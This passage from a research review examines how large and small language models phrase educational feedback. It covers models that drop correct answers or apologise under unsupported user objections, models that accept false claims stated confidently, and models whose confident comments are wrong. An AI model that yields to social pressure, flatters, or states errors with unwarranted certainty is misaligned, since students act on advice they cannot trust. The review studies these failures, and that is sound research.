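The layers often conflicted. About a third of the replies contained an apology, and 58.7% of those still maintained the original claim. When one user doubted that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, the model told the user they were right, repeated the date and apologized for the error. A student could easily take such a reply as a retraction. Apologies also became more common as the objections became stronger, rising from 22.5% to 42.4%, so they seem to reflect social pressure more than new doubt about the answer.

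Size did not predict how firmly a model held its position. The sample included five small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, two with 70 and 72 billion, and seven that the researchers classed as frontier models. GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5 7B were the furthest apart in size, but they abandoned their claims at similar rates, in 0.8% and 1.8% of replies. DeepSeek 7B, which is the same size as Qwen2.5 7B, did so in 40%.

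The share of replies that maintained the claim varied just as widely. Grok 4.1 and both Qwen models were 25 to 28 points above the average and maintained it in roughly nine out of ten replies. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 were 24 to 31 points below the average. Haiku was in the frontier group but was also much more likely than average to treat the user as the authority.

The two Qwen models are the closest to a controlled comparison, because they are from the same generation and differ about tenfold in size. Both usually stood by their claims. While doing so, the larger model was more likely than average to validate the user and the smaller one much less likely, so the smaller model came across as blunter but no firmer. Mistral 7B was blunt in a different way, in that it backed up its replies with bare assertion far more often than average (by 47 points) and so kept its authority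 without giving the user a reason to accept it.

The small models were mostly older than the frontier models, so improvements in training could be hiding an effect of size. All the objections came from templates, and the researchers observed only one reply to each. Llama 3.3 70B, which coded the replies, was also one of the fourteen models tested. It agreed with a human expert on claim outcomes in 71% of a sample, though two human coders agreed with each other only 69% of the time. Most of the disagreement was about whether a claim had been maintained or slightly modified. Agreement was better on whether the model kept or dropped its claim, and the gap between 2% and 40% is far too large for coding errors to explain.

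### Accepting a user's false belief

Larger models in some families are harder to mislead with a false statement. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) put false claims such as "The capital of France is London" before factual questions. They used 3,462 facts and worded each false claim in 19 ways. In this example, they asked whether London was the capital of France and whether Paris was, and counted the model as accepting the claim only if it said yes to London and no to Paris. They used only facts that the model got right without the false claim, so that they wouldn't mistake ignorance for persuasion.

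In the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models accepted fewer false claims. The post-trained Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters accepted nearly all of them. The post-trained Qwen3 models accepted false claims at a high rate, which stayed about the same from 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. The largest of these uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time, though, so the range of sizes is narrower than it looks.

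Commands like "Remember that London is the capital of France" and appeals to authority were unusually persuasive, while claims hedged with "might" were unusually unpersuasive. A model could therefore be more likely to agree with a student who states a misconception confidently than with one who is unsure, even though the confident student needs correction more.

Du and colleagues suggest that larger models may resist false claims because they store more knowledge and hold it more firmly, but the experiment doesn't test this. The experiment also differs from a dispute, because the user stated the false belief before the model had responded. This may partly explain why the Qwen3 models gave in so often here, while the older Qwen2.5 models rarely gave in to the objections in the study by Alnasser and colleagues.

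### Modesty or instability?

Giving way easily counts as claiming less authority only if the model does it more often when it is wrong or when the other side has good reasons. Otherwise, it only shows that the model's answers are unstable.

The objections that Alnasser and colleagues used contained no new evidence, and about 96% of the models' original answers to the factual questions were correct. If a model makes 100 factual claims, 96 of them true, and drops 40% regardless of whether they are true, it gives up about 38 true claims and 2 false ones. DeepSeek 7B may have been less accurate than average, and its 40% also includes replies about advice, where referring someone to a doctor can be sensible. On factual questions, though, backing down must have made it abandon far more right answers than wrong ones. Alnasser and colleagues also cite a study by Laban and colleagues, in which models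 reversed about 46% of their answers when asked "are you sure?" Accuracy fell by 17% on average, although modest reconsideration should have raised it.

In the experiment with two latitudes, Kumaran and colleagues also told Gemma 3 12B how often the advising model was right, so they could calculate how far Gemma's confidence should have moved. Suppose Gemma is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 60% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

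(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 73%

and it should keep its answer. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, it changed its choice more than half the time in such cases unless its initial confidence was above 92%. It was also swayed by an adviser who was right only 50% of the time, which is no better than a coin toss. Across all the levels of accuracy, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it by about the right amount.

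Gemma changed its answer more often when the adviser's stated accuracy was higher and less often when its own confidence was higher. In an easier test, Gemma had to pick the even number out of two. It corrected the answer 74.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced its original answer with the wrong one, but changed its original answer only 8.8% of the time when they had left it in place. Gemma therefore responded to the right factors but gave far too much weight to disagreement.

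DeepSeek 7B did about as well as the other models on the latitude questions but showed no ability to follow another model's advice. This appears to be the same model that abandoned 40% of its claims when users objected. If so, its concessions are hard to describe as modesty, because it dropped claims in response to objections that came with no evidence but did not follow advice that came with a stated accuracy.

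A model can be over-authoritative in its first comment even if it yields for good reasons when challenged. Llama 3.1 8B often backed down under pressure, but on Shen's misconception questions it was right half the time and had a median confidence of at least 80%. Asking "are you sure?" might get it to reconsider, but a student who accepts the first comment won't see it back down.

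## Feedback from small and large models compared

Several research teams have given small and large models the same feedback task, but none appears to have measured how certain the comments sound. They measured which feedback students prefer, how encouraging or polite it is, and how often it is wrong. In most of these studies, small models make more mistakes than large ones but sound about as friendly. There is little evidence that small models sound less sure than large ones.

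### What students preferred

Students sometimes like a small model's feedback best. *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (Liu, Simion and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4 with Llama 3.1 8B in three university courses. Both models received the same prompt, which told them to act as an experienced writing professor. They had to give feedback on each rubric criterion, with their reasoning and suggestions for improvement, but no grade. A search tool added relevant passages from the course materials.

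Each student saw three unlabeled comments on their own work side by side, one from each model and one from a teaching assistant or instructor. They chose their favorite, rated all three, and finally guessed which ones came from AI.

| Course | Students | Preferred Llama 3.1 8B | Preferred GPT-4 | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating systems (third year) | 80 | 61.25% | 15% | 23.75% |
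| Introductory computer science | 176 | 54.5% | 30.1% | 15.3% |
| Writing about AI (third year) | 7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the operating systems course, students also rated Llama's feedback significantly better for readability, actionability and overall quality. In the introductory course, they found the human comments the most readable but generally rated Llama's higher on everything else. The researchers put this down to tight marking deadlines, which led the human markers to write short summaries.

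The writing instructor spent about four and a half hours on 13 reports, quoting passages and giving page numbers in the comments. All seven students correctly guessed the source of every comment, so their choice was hardly blind. With so few students, the result mainly shows that a teacher who has time can do much better than either model.

These results don't show that the small model's feedback was less overconfident, because the researchers did not ask students how certain the comments sounded or check whether the comments were right. Students praised both models for their headings and bullet points, and some in the introductory course treated length as a sign of usefulness. Sounding more human doesn't explain Llama's lead, since 76% of students in the operating systems course recognized its feedback as AI-generated, while only 51% recognized GPT-4's.

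The preference could even mean that Llama sounded more certain. People who rate answers for AI developers often favor confident ones, and one student in the Toronto study complained that "AI is vague because it wants to be neutral". If other students felt the same, a more tentative model would have lost votes.

Students also called the tone of the AI feedback "cold and distant", but the paper doesn't link this remark to a particular model. Another complaint was about Llama, which had advised a student to add sources from the early 2010s. The student rejected the advice, pointing out that there were virtually no relevant papers on generative AI from that time.

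### Harsh, encouraging and polite comments

In *SEFL*, Zhang, Dilling and colleagues (2025) collected remarks about tone while trying to improve the feedback of five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They had one copy of Llama 3.1 70B act as a student who made deliberate mistakes and another act as a teacher who commented on them. They then trained the five models on the resulting examples. Three raters who worked in higher education compared each model's feedback before and after training and chose the better version, considering accuracy, actionability, conciseness and tone.

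Raters preferred the trained version of the largest model, Qwen2.5 14B, to its earlier version in 94%, 77% and 81% of cases. These figures don't show whether its feedback was better or gentler than a smaller model's.

In their written remarks, raters said that Llama 3.2 1B occasionally sounded harsh, and one said the same of the untrained Llama 3.2 3B, though harsh feedback doesn't necessarily sound certain. Qwen2.5 14B received more favorable remarks on tone and clarity than the smaller models did. These remarks are limited evidence of tone, because they were optional and raters mostly left them when something stood out, usually a problem.

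These remarks do not fully support the paper's summary, which states that larger models are more consistent and "better at supporting student autonomy". If larger models did support autonomy better, they would leave more decisions to the student and so sound less controlling, but the comments about autonomy were mostly neutral. Remarks about the consistency of the two largest models were more often negative than positive. Llama 3.1 8B, which is smaller than the Qwen model, was the only model with clearly more positive than negative remarks about actionability and user-friendliness.

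Buddarapu, Babalola and Lynch, in *Scalable Argumentative Writing Support*, scored tone directly. They had six small models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write feedback on 1,000 essays from PERSUADE, a collection of argumentative essays by students in grades 6 to 12. GPT-4o, acting as the LLM judge, scored the feedback from 1 to 5:

| Model | Parameters | Specificity | Constructiveness | Actionability | Tone |
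|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | undisclosed | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.97 | 4.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 3.69 | 3.70 | 3.22 | 4.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 3.61 | 3.58 | 3.19 | 4.18 |
| Gemma 7B | 7 billion | 3.12 | 3.35 | 2.91 | 4.20 |
| Phi-4-mini | 4.2 billion | 3.89 | 3.71 | 3.37 | 4.09 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 3.47 | 3.61 | 3.15 | 4.17 |
| Gemma 2B | 2 billion | 2.78 | 3.02 | 2.60 | 3.91 |

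Buddarapu and colleagues conclude that the small models achieved 68 to 78% of the quality of proprietary models. That range fits only the best small model, Phi-4-mini, and excludes tone. The equivalent range for Gemma 2B is 52 to 61%. The percentages are also inflated for every model, because even the lowest possible score, 1 out of 5, would count as about 20%.

The small models came closest to Claude on tone, scored on a scale from punitive or clinical to encouraging. Their tone scores varied little and did not rise steadily with size. Gemma 7B had the most encouraging tone of the six but was the second worst for specificity.

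In the paper's sample comments, Gemma 2B told a student "Good job on this essay" and recommended writing more sentences and checking the spelling. Claude suggested citing a particular local park from the town's budget. Neither comment was hedged. Claude's was riskier in one respect, because a specific suggestion can be wrong, while advice to check spelling suits almost any student. The scoring did not cover accuracy, so it can't show how often either kind of comment was mistaken.

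*Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) measured politeness, which is a little closer to hedging. It analyzed replies from expert tutors, novice tutors and seven models to the same student errors in 296 math dialogues. The models included the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. A classifier estimated each reply's politeness from cues such as softened and indirect wording.

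All seven models, small and large, were more polite than the expert tutors. The quality of their replies varied much more than their politeness. Human annotators recorded whether each reply identified the mistake, located it, offered guidance and made clear what to do next. Larger models generally did better on these criteria, while Phi-3, one of the two lightweight models, did about as badly as the novice tutors. Among replies to the same error, more polite ones tended to be worse. As with teachers' hedges, the softened wording may express tact rather than doubt.

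### Mistakes by small and large models

The clearest failure of a small model comes from programming. In *Open, Small, Rigmarole*, Azaiz, Kiesler and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.2 3B on 55 student submissions from an introductory Java course at LMU Munich. Students had to print the odd numbers from 1 to 10 in one exercise and build a queue, a structure that returns items in the order they arrived, in the other. The researchers prompted the model to find all kinds of errors and provide hints, and ran it three times on each submission, which produced 165 comments.

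None of the comments were completely correct. The model mixed correct and incorrect suggestions in 86% of them and got every correction wrong in the other 14%. It correctly found and located all the bugs in only 9%.

The model also treated only 16% of correct submissions as correct. The reported rates imply that when it treated a submission as incorrect, it was right about 68% of the time overall and about 54% of the time on the odd-numbers exercise. If students read an unhedged "your program contains an error" as 95% certain, they would overestimate the comment's reliability on that exercise by about 41 percentage points.

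Some of the false corrections were absurd, such as advice to rename a variable from "size" to "size". Others could easily mislead a beginner. In one case, the model stated flatly that the semicolon after a print statement was unnecessary. Java requires that semicolon, so a student who followed the advice would break a working program.

The prompt asked for errors, which may have encouraged false alarms, but this can't be the whole explanation because GPT-4 Turbo performed much better in earlier research with the same prompt and submissions. The scheme for classifying the comments came from that research, and none of Llama's comments fit its category for completely correct corrections.

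Azaiz and colleagues also compare Llama with first-semester students who reviewed each other's code in earlier studies. Llama and the students were about equally good overall at telling correct programs from incorrect ones (66% and 64%), but the students recognized 42% of the correct programs. In one of those studies, the students' reviews had a median length of 13 words, compared with 413 for Llama's comments. A beginner might reasonably take a long, structured report more seriously than a classmate's one-line remark, although Llama's reports were no more reliable in this comparison.

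Small commercial models can also have high error rates. Qian and colleagues, who first called their framework *Dean of LLM Tutors*, found hallucinations in 19.5% of the comments by GPT-4.1 nano and 1% of those by GPT-4.1, a larger model from the same generation. Their automated reviewer also scored the comments out of 100 for content quality (motivational tone, clarity, specificity, alignment with the assignment, and whether they identified strengths and weaknesses). Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite scored lowest, at 91, so nano must have scored higher. Nano's comments therefore scored well for content quality even though about one in five contained something false or contradictory.

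The best comparison of tone and accuracy within model families is *CSTutorBench*, a test for teaching middle school students to program a virtual robot with drag-and-drop blocks. Lane and Kageler (2026), in *CSTutorBench*, put 17 invented student questions to eleven models. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the replies, and a human reviewer checked every score. "Tone" again meant encouraging and patient, while "accuracy" meant making no false claims about the blocks, the sensors or the robot. The table gives the percentage of available points:

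| Model | Parameters | Tone | Accuracy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 79% | 47% | 50% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4 billion | 91% | 71% | 72% |
| OLMo 3 | 7 billion | 50% | 41% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 8 billion | 82% | 76% | 77% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 billion | 88% | 85% | 79% |
| gpt-oss | 20 billion | 71% | 76% | 64% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 91% | 76% | 69% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 30 billion | 74% | 53% | 52% |
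| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 94% | 94% | 89% |
| Qwen3.6 | 35 billion | 91% | 82% | 78% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion | 74% | 85% | 73% |

Both generations of Gemma include a small and a larger model. The Gemma 4 models differed by 3 percentage points on tone (one point out of 34) but by 23 on accuracy. The Gemma 3 models differed by 12 on tone and 29 on accuracy. The small models were nearly as encouraging as the larger ones but made many more false claims. Lane and Kageler did not measure how firmly the models worded their claims, but if the wording was equally firm, the small models were more over-authoritative.

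Size was a poor predictor of performance across model families. Qwen3.5, with 9 billion parameters, matched the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron on accuracy and beat it on tone. These comparisons are rough because each model answered only 17 questions, once each. The test also revealed a problem with using small models as judges. Phi-4 14B, which is slightly above the size limit used here, gave one model's replies 91 to 96%, while a human rater gave them 61%.

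### What the comments are about

Feedback can also be more or less authoritative depending on what it comments on. Telling a student to add more detail commits the model to less than saying that a sentence contains a mistake. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues, 2026) classified comments on college students' paragraphs by their main focus, with categories including mistakes, praise, requests for more detail (elaboration) and requests for clarification. It compared comments from six models with those of the students' own teachers.

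The two small models gave different kinds of feedback. When the prompt included no information about the categories, more than 60% of Llama 3.1 8B's comments pointed out mistakes, while more than half of Mistral 7B's comments were requests for elaboration. The models are almost the same size, so size can't explain this difference.

In the composition course, Mistral 7B pointed out mistakes in no more than 2% of its comments on any draft, while Mistral 24B, a larger model from the same family, did so in 25 to 40%. In this limited sense, the smaller model's feedback made weaker claims. But about three-quarters of the smaller model's comments asked for elaboration, and the mix of comments did not change significantly from one draft to the next. It may have pointed out few mistakes because it did not detect them.

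One example in the paper shows how the wording could vary. A student had written about sharing enthusiasms with a twin, such as the musical *Hamilton* and a group of superhero series. The teacher praised the details but asked how they worked together and who the audience was. Three of the models commented as follows:

- **Llama 3.1 8B** stated that the paragraph was "dominated by simple sentences". In the grammatical sense this is false, since five of its seven sentences contain a subordinate clause.
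- **Mistral 7B** wrote that the paragraph "could benefit from more specific details", although the teacher had singled out the details for praise.
- **Gemini 2 Flash** wrote that the paragraph "feels a bit repetitive" because several sentences in a row began with "I love". The repetition is real.

Llama, a small model, made the least hedged claim, which was wrong. Mistral 7B, which is slightly smaller, hedged a doubtful suggestion, and the commercial model worded an accurate observation tentatively. Small models therefore don't all express certainty in the same way, though a single paragraph can't establish a pattern.

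Models of all sizes rarely gave comments that were mainly praise. In the composition course, praise was the main focus of 27% of the teacher's comments on first drafts and 85% of those on final drafts, but of no more than 0.2% of any model's comments at any stage. This seems to contradict *Beyond Score Accuracy*, in which models praised about half of even the weakest answers. The difference may arise because Almousa and colleagues gave each comment a single label, so a compliment followed by a criticism could count as a criticism. Even so, the models kept suggesting improvements to paragraphs that the teacher considered finished. A student who received such a comment on a final draft could easily conclude that the paragraph still had a problem.

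### Differences other than size

In most of these comparisons, the models differ in several ways besides size. In the Toronto study, for example, the small model, Llama 3.1 (2024), was also newer than GPT-4 (2023). Different companies had trained the two models on different data and in different ways. Liu and colleagues also ran Llama in a compressed form, with 4 bits per parameter instead of the usual 16, which can make a model less accurate. The study therefore shows that students preferred one compressed model to one older commercial model, but not which of these differences mattered.

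A newer model can outscore a much larger, older one. In *CSTutorBench*, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model scored slightly higher overall than the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, and the same for tone. Gemma 4's accuracy was still 5 points lower, so the newer training seems to have improved its manner and teaching more than its knowledge of the robot.

Post-training can change a model's tone without changing its size. In *SEFL*, one rater found the wording of Llama 3.2 3B harsh before the additional training, while another praised the trained version's encouraging tone. All five models learned from feedback written by the same 70-billion-parameter model, so the training may also have made them sound more alike. Specialization can also matter. Qwen3-Coder, a model trained to write code, came near the bottom of *CSTutorBench* even though the subject was programming. Its replies were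 too long and technical for middle school students.

Changing the prompt had an effect of similar size. Lane and Kageler first gave the models about 50 words of teaching instructions, then expanded these to about 400, telling the models to acknowledge what was working before addressing errors and to guide students towards a solution. Ten of the eleven models improved. Tone scores rose by an average of 18.7%, at least as large as the difference between the small and large Gemma 3 models, but accuracy hardly changed. The researchers wrote the longer prompt after seeing the models' answers to the same 17 questions, so the gains may be smaller on new ones.

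Longer comments are also more likely to contain errors because they make more claims, and a comment with even one false claim is not completely correct. Llama 3.2 3B's comments on the two Java exercises were typically 16% and 22% longer than GPT-4 Turbo's. Qian and colleagues limited the effect of length by asking all their models for fewer than 300 words.

The evidence also depends heavily on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, which appears in the Toronto study, *SEFL*, the PERSUADE study, the comparison of math tutors and the study of feedback focus. Students preferred its comments to GPT-4's, but GPT-4o scored them well below Claude's for actionability. In the study of feedback focus, Llama was unusually quick to point out mistakes. The model dates from 2024, and newer small models may behave differently.

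## How learners respond to confident, hedged and mistaken feedback

Over-authoritative feedback does harm only when a student acts on it. Suppose a model's feedback on the school uniforms essay includes the mistaken comment "The survey does not support your thesis." The student has to judge from the wording how much to trust the comment, then decide whether to check it. A student who takes it as near certain may delete good evidence and misunderstand what counts as evidence, which could affect later essays. A hedge might prompt the student to reread the survey, but if the comment were correct, it might give the student an excuse to ignore it.

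No experiment seems to trace how the wording of feedback affects learners' trust and error detection, and through them, learning. Studies of wording mostly stop at trust or error detection, and those that measure learning mostly vary the errors in the feedback.

### Confident wording and missed errors

People report fewer errors in an explanation that sounds confident. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers a model-written explanation of why the behavior in a picture and caption was or wasn't morally acceptable. The researchers planted errors in some explanations by removing a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They also changed a few words in each explanation to give it a randomly chosen tone. Hedged versions used words like "might" and "perhaps", neutral ones "likely" and "suggests", and confident ones "definitely"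 and "obvious".

| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the model (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

The confident tone made people less likely to report an error, but it didn't make them trust or agree with the model more. A survey of whether students trust their feedback tool could therefore miss the effect. The difference between the hedged and neutral versions was small enough to be due to chance, so avoiding boosters may matter more than adding hedges.

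The percentages appear to include explanations without errors, because they average about 46%, while detection rates for the three kinds of error average 58%. Fewer false alarms could therefore explain part of the drop, since 15.5% of the people who read a sound explanation reported an error in it. The participants were also judging moral questions rather than comments on their own work, and the researchers asked them directly whether the reasoning contained an error, which students are seldom asked.

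Missing steps were the hardest errors to spot. People noticed 39% of them, compared with 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details, and the confident tone made the most difference for missing steps. People who missed an error agreed with the model and trusted it about as much as those who had read a sound explanation. The models in *Beyond Score Accuracy* often failed to mention a misconception at all, and these results suggest that students are unlikely to notice such omissions.

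### The same hedge in another language

How much doubt a hedge conveys depends partly on the language. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Participants answered hard geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, half in English and half in their other language. They saw only the opening of an AI agent's answer ("I think it's...") and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves, so they had little besides the wording to judge it by.

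The same people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge more, so a Japanese reader may see "I think" as normal phrasing rather than a warning. GPT-4o also hedged more in Japanese. When asked to include an expression of certainty, it chose a weak one 59% of the time in Japanese and about 4% in English. The extra hedges didn't protect Japanese readers, because readers discounted them.

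Rathi and colleagues also measured how often people relied on strongly worded answers, and how often such answers were wrong when models took a multiple-choice exam:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strongly worded answers | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong: GPT-4o | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong: Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 43% | 66% | 53% |
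| Strongly worded answers that were wrong: Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |

Multiplying the reliance rate by a model's error rate estimates how often a reader would rely on a strongly worded answer that is wrong. The result is 25% in English and 55% in Japanese for Llama 3.1 8B, and 24% and 42% for the 70-billion-parameter version. The smaller model is therefore riskier, but only slightly in English. The estimate uses one reliance rate per language for all three models, so the differences between models come entirely from their error rates. It also combines results from two tasks, and Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support Japanese.

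In German, the small model's strong wording did not indicate whether its answers were correct. It got 77% of the questions wrong, both overall and when it sounded certain.

Plain answers, with neither a hedge nor a booster, may be even riskier than answers with a booster. Rathi and colleagues report that people rely on them more. This supports assuming that readers take an unhedged comment to be nearly certain.

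### What mistaken feedback does to learning

Beginners seldom catch a tutor's mistakes, even when they have the means to check. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built an introductory statistics chatbot that was programmed to make factual errors. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) gives the main figures. The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, used the chatbot while solving practice problems. They also had an online textbook, search engines and a small bonus for reporting faulty answers, but they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error.

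Participants who encountered errors solved 25 to 30% of the practice problems correctly, compared with 60 to 66% for those whose chatbot made none. Some in the first group may have noticed an error without reporting it, but their lower accuracy suggests that most didn't notice.

Some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already believed, which helps little when the subject is new to them. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better. Tiffany Li, who led the research, attributes this partly to how eloquent and confident chatbots sound. Participants who trusted the chatbot less did report more errors, but the study didn't vary the chatbot's wording, so it can't show how much of the problem was due to tone. People with little prior knowledge lost more accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, and non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors.

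An experiment on mathematics tutoring produced a more surprising result. Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, randomly assigned 252 learners to one of four groups. Each group worked on twelve problems and took the same test questions before and after:

| Feedback from the model | Significant improvement? | Compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | Yes | Learned more |
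| Half of the comments wrong | No | No significant difference |
| All comments wrong | Yes | Learned more, spent more time, felt more confused |
| None | No | – |

Learners who received only wrong feedback learned more than those who received no feedback. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that the learners given wrong feedback noticed the errors and thought harder about the problems. Learners rated the feedback as less accurate when it contained more errors. Those with more prior knowledge were better at recognizing wrong feedback, but prior knowledge made no significant difference to how much they learned.

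Errors in feedback are still a concern. Learners can easily recognize a tutor that is always wrong, and the group whose feedback was wrong half the time did not improve significantly. Real feedback is usually more reliable. Herklotz and colleagues found errors in only 7% of GPT-4's comments on the Munich statistics exam, and someone who has read thirteen correct comments has little reason to suspect the fourteenth. The experiment didn't test error rates this low or measure long-term effects. It is also unclear whether learners found the wrong feedback useful, because the published summary contradicts itself on this point.

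An earlier study, *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023), compared types of error, which Steinbach and colleagues did not do. It examined an automatic grader for exercises in which students explain in plain English what a piece of code does. As Orgill (2026) summarizes the results, students learned less when the grader marked their wrong answers as right, because they were less likely to suspect a mistake. Marking right answers as wrong harmed only some students, and probably affected more engaged students less, so unearned praise may do more damage than unearned criticism.

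Students can read a suggestion about their essay before deciding whether to use it, but many still accept bad advice. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) had students in a university data science course write a short research proposal. GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions, four of them deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion cited a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another recommended irrelevant data. Students who only chose which suggestions to accept took 81% of the sound ones and 65% of the flawed ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent.

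A second group had to justify each decision in writing. These students accepted only 41% of the flawed suggestions, and no fewer of the sound ones than the first group did. The first group must therefore have been able to reject more of the bad advice, but had no particular reason to stop and consider it. Some gaps in knowledge remained, and many of the justifications were superficial. Knight, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) warn in *Ceci n'est pas une explication* that teachers, too, can find it difficult to detect faults in the feedback from AI language-learning tools.

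### Who students think wrote the feedback

Readers also judge feedback by who or what they think wrote it, and they are bad at guessing. In *Feedback on Feedback*, Rüdian, Podelo and colleagues (2025) gave 16 trainee teachers their instructor's comments on a reflective essay about a poem, and gave 16 others comments written by Llama 3 70B. The prompt included ten examples of the instructor's earlier feedback for the model to imitate. Ten of the 32 trainees said they weren't sure who had written their feedback. Of the other 22, 13 guessed correctly, which is hardly better than chance.

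In both groups, 44% of the students described the feedback as motivating. The researchers then asked them to assume the feedback had been automatic. Of all 32 students, 62.5% said this would make it less valuable, and 44% mentioned the teacher's lack of interest or appreciation. None expected a positive emotional effect. These answers describe how students thought they would react, which may differ from how they would treat a useful comment.

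Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Expert or Peer?*, measured both opinions and actions. They gave 273 trainee teachers a badly written learning goal for a mathematics lesson, along with one of 30 comments on it. Experts, fellow students and ChatGPT-4 had each written ten of these. Participants guessed the source, rated the comment and then rewrote the learning goal:

| Actual source | Participants who identified it | Suggestions they implemented |
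|---|---|---|
| Fellow student | 46% | 42% |
| Expert | 40% | 45% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 36% | 52% |

Random guessing would have been right a third of the time. Participants tended to attribute longer comments to experts, and their guesses had no clear connection with quality. A wordy model could therefore seem more authoritative than it is.

Participants rated ChatGPT-4's comments as more useful when they thought a person had written them. Those who credited a fellow student rated them 1.2 points higher on a 10-point scale than those who correctly identified the model. Because participants were guessing, this doesn't prove that their belief about the source raised the ratings. People who disliked a comment may have been quicker to attribute it to a machine. But Jacobsen and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Mertens and colleagues labeled AI-written comments at random. Teachers rated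 those labeled as AI less credible, useful and fair, and 73% preferred the version labeled as a teacher's.

Participants' beliefs about the source had no detectable effect on how many suggestions they implemented. Only the quality of the comment, as rated by trained coders, had a detectable effect. However, participants were instructed to implement the feedback's suggestions, not their own ideas. The source might matter more to students who are free to ignore a comment.

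Students can reject poor feedback without knowing who or what wrote it. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* cites an earlier study in which students rejected more than 40% of AI comments on their academic writing but less than 20% of their instructors' comments. The 2026 paper also attributes a general preference for expert feedback to incorrect and irrelevant AI comments. A "written by AI" label could make students more cautious, but it would reduce their trust in good comments as well as bad ones without showing them which to check.

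### The case against hedging

Tentative feedback can be specific enough to act on. For example, "The survey probably doesn't support your thesis, because it asks about school pride and not about bullying" shows the student exactly what to check. Hedged feedback is harder to act on when it is vague, as in "Your evidence could perhaps be stronger." A student in the Toronto writing study complained that AI feedback was vague.

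Specific content seems to help. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) examined what happened after students told an AI tutor that they were confused. Replies with analogies, comparisons or worked examples tended to precede better understanding, while longer replies tended to precede more confusion. Harder problems may have needed longer replies, so this doesn't prove that length caused the confusion. Still, qualifications that add length without content are unlikely to help.

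A more serious objection to hedging is that students may ignore a correct comment because it sounds unsure. Suppose 70 of 100 comments are right, and a student who can't tell which ones follows 80% of them. If hedging every comment reduced that to 50%, the student would follow 9 fewer wrong comments but also 21 fewer right ones. Such a student would lose more good advice than bad whenever the model is right more than half the time.

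Hedging only the wrong comments would avoid most of this loss. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the researchers knew which of an AI partner's contributions to a joint task were wrong and hedged only those. People's acceptance of the wrong contributions fell from 59% to 34%. Their acceptance of the correct ones fell from 79% to 74%, a difference that could be due to chance.

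No feedback tool can identify its own mistakes perfectly. When the system placed hedges according to its own estimate of its uncertainty, it hedged some correct contributions, which made people doubt those too. It also left some errors unhedged, and acceptance of these rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. Readers may have taken the lack of a hedge as a sign of high confidence. If so, hedging some comments makes the unhedged ones, including those that are wrong, seem more authoritative.

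Readers might also learn to ignore hedges that appear everywhere. The Japanese results fit this idea, since people gave less weight to hedges in a language where hedges are common. But those habits come from a lifetime of using the language, so the results don't show how quickly students would start to ignore a chatbot's "perhaps".

A general warning about mistakes can change learners' behavior at first. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) reports a study of 252 seventh graders in Tokyo who practiced equations with a cartoon fox as their tutor. Some read that the fox "can make mistakes", while the others read only that they should pay attention to its messages. All received the same prewritten, correct hints. Those who read the warning asked for an average of 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for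 the others, but the groups did not differ significantly in error rates or time taken.

Students warned that the fox was unreliable asked it for more help. They may have wanted to check one hint against another, or the warning may have made them less sure of themselves. The warning appeared only three times over two lessons, too short a period to show whether students would eventually stop reading it.

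### Stated confidence and learning

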